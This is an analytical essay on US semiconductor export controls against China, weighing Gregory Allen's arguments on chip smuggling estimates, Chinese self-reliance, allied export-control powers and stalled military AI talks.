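Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers brought China computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The researchers used two methods. They added up indictments and press investigations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the volume each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

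Two schemes account for most of the documented cases. One is an alleged diversion of servers made by the American company Supermicro, and the other involves chips apparently missing from the Malaysian data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Neither allegation had been proved in court when the estimate appeared. The estimate also depends heavily on the researchers' guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips. But other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

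Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributes most of this to Chinese-made chips and remote access to chips abroad. A second calculation for ChinaTalk, working backwards from demand, gave almost the same answer, although its author acknowledged a lot of guesswork.

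The estimates of China's share of world computing power differ largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading AI chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI | AI computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | All computing power available to China, including chips rented abroad | About 14% |

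On the second measure, the American share is 72 per cent. This gap fits Allen's claim that controls have held China back, but American companies have also spent far more, so the controls can't account for all of it. The smuggling estimate supports the warning about enforcement he gave Congress's advisory commission in 2023.

### Do controls speed up China's own industry?

Critics of the controls still argue that a ban hands customers to Chinese competitors, an argument Allen answered in 2022. They add that sales to China pay for American research. American Affairs describes Chinese companies planning for a future largely without American technology, and Beijing giving Huawei more freedom to drive progress.

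Allen responded most fully in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a November 2024 CSIS study of companies that make chipmaking equipment. China wanted to replace foreign suppliers well before the modern controls began in 2018. A 2015 government plan set a target of 30 per cent Chinese equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre production by 2025, and called for Chinese EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and became a leading maker of electric cars, though the United States imposed no export controls on either industry. Allen argued that technical difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than controls do. He cited a Bernstein Research assessment that China would probably beat its targets in chip design and manufacturing but might miss them in equipment and materials.

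This comparison is flawed because Washington deliberately controls the things China finds hardest to make, so slow progress in equipment could reflect the difficulty, the controls or both. China's progress in solar cells shows that it can advance without controls to spur it, but not whether controls make it advance faster. Allen acknowledged part of this when he warned readers against drawing quick conclusions from such cases.

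His financial data bear more directly on the question. Research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, one would expect growth to have sped up. Allen presented the conclusion that they did not as plausible, not proven, since China's rush to stockpile foreign machines could also have held back demand for Chinese ones. A larger problem is that the data leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts. The study therefore omits the company whose spending matters most, since Allen's report on the phone had described Huawei as the leader of China's whole effort.

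The argument about lost research money looks weak so far for equipment. The three largest American suppliers increased their sales in China faster than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though part of that growth came from stockpiling and executives expected orders to fall. Allen also found something critics could use against the policy. American companies were increasingly supplying China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, partly because early rules applied only to goods leaving American soil. In 2016 the three companies' sales to China were 1.1 times the value of equipment shipped there from the United States, and by 2024 they were 3.1 times that value.

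YMTC's history gives some support to both sides. In 2019 it had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US controls applied to it yet. Allen cited this as evidence that loosening the rules would not stop such efforts. But YMTC acted because it feared future controls after Washington had restricted the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, so the critics are right that controls on one company can motivate others. Allen conceded that controls had made China want its own equipment more, but denied that this was enough for China to succeed in producing it. He wrote that controls had "both helped and hindered" Chinese companies, and repeated this to the Senate in December 2025.

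In both places Allen also argued that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep financing its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve America's lead. The comparison works well for chipmaking machines, which Chinese companies copy, but less well for AI chips, because Nvidia's customers also come to depend on its CUDA software, as Allen had accepted in 2022.

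Allen has said little about the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip, or the stronger H200, to China. In the 2023 interview he called the H20 inferior to what Nvidia had sold China before, and said that BIS might allow a few hundred to a university while refusing thousands to a large company such as Baidu. In March 2025 he noted that Nvidia had reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 and that DeepSeek could use them to run its models. His Senate testimony, given just before the H200 decision, mentions neither chip, but he argued there that no American policy would persuade China to stop replacing American chips, which counts against the sale.

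Others argued directly against such sales. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argued that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that equipment controls already limit how many chips Huawei can make, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Chinese suppliers whatever America sells. The H20 supports IFP's claim about Beijing. After Washington lifted its restrictions on the chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. American sales can do little to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if Beijing turns the chips away.

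### Would China have built the first million-chip cluster?

Allen made his boldest claim about the benefits of the controls in the same testimony. He said it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that, without the Biden administration's ban, China would have built the first AI data centre with a million chips. The world's largest AI data centre in March 2025 had about 200,000.

Allen had some evidence. He wrote in his DeepSeek report that before the controls, leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business said in May 2025 that limited computing resources were its most severe problem. The Chinese state could have paid for such a project if the companies couldn't.

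A million leading chips would cost between $25 billion and $60 billion at the prices Allen gave the Senate. Nvidia's entire revenue from China was $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, a figure the controls had already reduced. One Chinese buyer would have had to secure all those chips during a shortage, competing with American companies that were also pleading for more. It would also have had to put them in one place, whereas the DeepSeek report cites an analysis that attributed China's shortage partly to many small, idle data centres. Allen testified that only detailed analysis could show what would have happened without controls, but he offered none for the million-chip cluster. A much safer claim is that China would have bought more and better Nvidia chips, and that American companies would have had fewer.

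## Hawkishness, allies and talks with Beijing

The criticism that Allen is a hawk doesn't depend on how many chips Huawei can make, because controls that work can still be needlessly aggressive. Part of it concerns his language and his view of China's AI industry, and the rest concerns cooperation, either with allies against China or with China itself.

### The case that Allen is a hawk

Most of the evidence comes from his October 2022 CSIS report. Allen called the four restrictions "chokeholds" and wrote that the US government designed them to put about 28 Chinese chip designers and supercomputing organisations out of business. He wanted America's allies to help with "keeping China's semiconductor industry down". When he warned that Pentagon research money might be helping China, he compared America to Goliath and China to David, and wanted every agency to support "the right team".

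Chinese sources used the image of strangling before Allen did. In July 2018 the newspaper of China's science ministry began a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on foreigners, using a phrase translated as "chokepoint" or "stranglehold". Xi Jinping used similar language in September 2020. Allen recounts both in his 2023 CSIS report on Beijing's response to the controls, *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*. But Xi was describing a danger to his own country, and Allen added the "intent to kill".

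Allen's reasoning about military-civil fusion matters more than the vocabulary. Like the government, he cited military-civil fusion to justify a ban on the whole country, and he added that examinations of Chinese military equipment had found it extremely reliant on American chips. Later evidence supports this last point. In CSET's *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips* (2025), an op-ed for The Hill, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul pointed to new signs that the Chinese military was acquiring and using American chips.

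This argument has no obvious stopping point. It shows that the army could get any chip on sale in China, but not how much the army would gain, while a countrywide ban affects every civilian buyer. In 2024 NPR asked Allen about a Chinese entrepreneur who was designing AI chips for self-driving cars and worried constantly about the Entity List. Allen thought the entrepreneur was right to worry. This was a forecast rather than a recommendation, but it shows how far official suspicion of commercial AI could reach. BIS limited the damage by using performance to define the banned chips, which made the 2022 ban much narrower than the reasoning behind it.

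Critics of the wider policy reject this way of thinking. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), an essay on the Trump administration's AI strategy, describes China hawks as "true believers" in a grand struggle with Chinese authoritarianism. It accuses business elites in both countries of stoking fears of being left behind. In *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, Wilkins (2026) argues that talk of national security hides a wish to protect America's economic dominance.

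These writers were attacking lawmakers, hawks in general and technology executives. The left-wing publications that did quote Allen, Sidecar and the World Socialist Web Site, cited him as evidence of Washington's aims. The complaint that hawkish talk feeds a race with China therefore applies to him only indirectly.

Provocative language can do damage, though. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20. Lutnick was defending more trade at the time and, unlike Allen, spoke for the government.

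### Describing the policy and endorsing it

Allen can fairly answer that the passage about strangling describes what the Biden administration intended. But the line about keeping China's chip industry down comes from his list of six gaps, where he is giving his own advice. For all six, he recommends a stronger or better coordinated policy, without suggesting that the government relax any restriction. He also calls the policy an astute step forward and explains how to close its loopholes, so he is endorsing it.

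Allen also replied that his title meant the future of AI, and that the controls affected only a small share of chip sales. Both points are correct, but his own report weakens the second. He expected the threshold to stay fixed, which would mean the ban came to cover much more of the market. He also wrote that this was not a policy of decoupling, then added "yet" in brackets.

Still, he supported denying China a particular set of technologies, and did not call for a general break in trade.

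### Are the allies partners or recruits?

Allen wanted allied support from the start. He pointed out in 2022 that the controls on Russia earlier that year had worked largely because every major chip-producing country except China joined them. In March 2023 he and Emily Benson published a study of the US deal with the Netherlands and Japan, and a collection of allied views followed in September. His March 2025 CSIS paper with Isaac Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, surveys what allied governments can legally do.

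Most allies built their export controls around international agreements meant to stop the spread of weapons. The broadest of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is little help against China's chip industry. Every member, including Russia, must consent before the group adds an item to its lists, and the process can take up to three years. The founding document also forbids members to direct the arrangement against any one state. Each ally therefore has to use its own laws to restrict chip-related exports to China.

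| What a government can restrict | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular goods | Yes, including for all of China and for some goods made abroad | Yes, but generally without China-wide chip controls (Taiwan is a partial exception) or the same reach abroad | Yes, including for single countries and for goods abroad |
| Particular customers | Entity List | No list in the EU; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | An equivalent of the Entity List, set out in October 2024 |
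| Particular uses | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, with the EU a possible exception | Any use likely to endanger national security or national interests |

If BIS puts a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, the Dutch government cannot simply copy the decision. Neither the EU nor its member states have such a list for exports, so the Dutch would have to use sanctions law instead. Japan has a list, but it covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and a commercial chipmaker may be involved with neither. Dutch and Japanese suppliers can then keep selling that company anything their own governments don't otherwise control, unless an American rule covers the sale.

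Governments can get around part of this by controlling the goods. Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation lets a member state restrict additional items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in June 2023 to require licences for some chipmaking machines. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. Allen and Goldston therefore concluded that allies had not kept up partly because they lacked legal powers, and partly because they lacked enforcement capacity and willingness.

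Whether allies should be willing is harder to answer, and the survey mostly assumes they should. It calls the existing international system inadequate for "U.S. national security requirements". Gina Raimondo put the American view more bluntly in December 2024, saying she had to work with Japan, Korea and Europe to "make damn sure" that China couldn't buy the same things from them.

That month, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign chipmaking machines containing any American chip. The rule also counted chips made with American machines as American, which in effect means every chip in the world. Allies negotiating with Washington under this rule are not entirely free to refuse.

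Some allies had their own reasons to join the controls. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for "economic de-risking" and cited China's fusion of its military and commercial sectors, much as Allen had. But joining also exposed allies to retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow this".

Washington has since loosened its own rules by letting Nvidia sell China better chips. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a briefing from the British institute BISI, warns that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea may now reconsider their restrictions. Washington made the change after the Dutch and Japanese had accepted limits on their equipment makers, which looks more like recruiting allies to an American policy than making a joint one.

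### The talks that China's military refused

In May 2022, Allen called substantive diplomacy with China on military AI "worth pursuing" in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*. He gave the example of a Chinese early-warning system that wrongly reports an American surprise attack, which might lead China to start a war while believing that it was striking back. He also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk, who had argued in April in CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* that the two countries needed to act against AI accidents even though trust between them was lower than in 2014.

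In the same commentary he disclosed that the Pentagon had twice asked China's military to discuss the subject while he worked at its AI centre, and that the Chinese side had refused both times to put it on the agenda. The US government had not publicly acknowledged this. Meanwhile a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, and a senior legislator, Fu Ying, were publicly calling for such rules or talks.

Allen thought Beijing had little incentive to go beyond calling for dialogue, because those calls were already improving its reputation and the United States was already publishing a good deal about its own safeguards. Chinese diplomats at the United Nations could not easily make up for this, because China's military belongs to the Communist Party, not to the government they represent.

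The October 2022 controls can't have caused either refusal, because both came earlier. Previous American measures against Chinese companies might have contributed. The account is Allen's own, and he gives neither the meeting dates nor any reason the Chinese side offered. *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) introduced an interview in which Allen discussed how China's mixing of commercial and military technology makes international cooperation difficult. That explanation puts much of the responsibility on Beijing.

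Xi and Biden did later agree, in 2024, that humans and not AI would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) credits a year of "grinding diplomacy" for the agreement. BIS had tightened the chip controls in October 2023, so strict controls did not make an agreement on AI impossible. But the agreement was narrow, and it would not prevent the accident Allen feared, because a false alarm can mislead a human commander too.

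### Beijing's response to the controls

Allen argued in his 2023 report that American restraint on chips would have gained very little. He saw April 2018 as the decisive moment, when Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American chips. ZTE had broken sanctions on Iran, paid a $1.2 billion fine and then violated the settlement. It went from healthy profits to near bankruptcy within months, before Trump rescued it at Xi's personal request.

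After that, Allen wrote, Chinese leaders believed they could never trust the United States over semiconductors. A senior American official told CSIS that China's effort to remove foreign technology was "already an eleven" on a scale of one to ten before October 2022. Allen concluded that Washington could no longer hope to talk China out of self-reliance and "now needed to ensure that the strategy failed".

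The ZTE case partly undercuts this argument because an American control prompted the push towards independence, as with YMTC. But Trump's rescue of the company did not restore trust, which is a reason to doubt that a concession on chips would calm the rivalry.

China was also preparing to retaliate. In April 2020 Xi called for making international supply chains more dependent on China, so that it could deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. China's first response to the October 2022 controls was nevertheless mild. It criticised the United States, filed a case at the World Trade Organization and, some months later, opened a cybersecurity review of the American memory-chip maker Micron.

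China later took much stronger measures. By March 2025 it had passed at least five laws in five years to strengthen its economic weapons, by Allen and Goldston's count, and its updated export control law copied several powers from American law. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, which American technology and defence companies need.

Allen had recognised this risk in general terms. A country that exploits a chokepoint gives its rivals a reason to escape it or to develop countermeasures. He compared this to Russia's use of its natural gas, which pushed Europe to look for energy elsewhere. But he thought the United States and its allies were already suffering most of the resulting harm before Biden took office. Beijing's mineral controls suggest that much more harm was still to come, although the trade war makes it hard to say which American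 measure Beijing was responding to.

### Trading controls for agreements

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes how the US could either bargain with China over the controls or enforce them strictly. Rhodium analysts Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds think a middle path is more likely. Bargaining is attractive because the US can't force China's military to discuss accidents or accept limits on AI weapons, and access to chips is one of the few things it could offer in return.

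The record so far gives this idea little support. In 2025, Washington withdrew its restriction on chip-design software in exchange for rare-earth magnets, not a promise about AI. The 2024 nuclear agreement came while BIS was tightening the chip controls. CNAS's 2026 proposal for further talks relies on both countries' interest in preventing accidents. Chips may not be much of a concession either, since BISI reports that China told customs authorities to block imports of Nvidia's H200 and warned technology companies against buying it unless necessary.

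If Allen is right that China will replace American chips whatever Washington does, relaxing the controls won't change China's industrial policy. But it might still persuade Beijing to agree to other things, such as regular talks between the two militaries.

Allen's more recent work has concentrated on competition. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his December 2025 Senate testimony, covered economic security, the costs and benefits of regulation, and China's strategy for spreading its AI. In 2026 the trailer for The AI Power Podcast listed AI safety as well as export controls among the show's topics, and described AI as "reshaping every dimension of national power". That December NPR interviewed him about the Chinese military's use of Nvidia chips.
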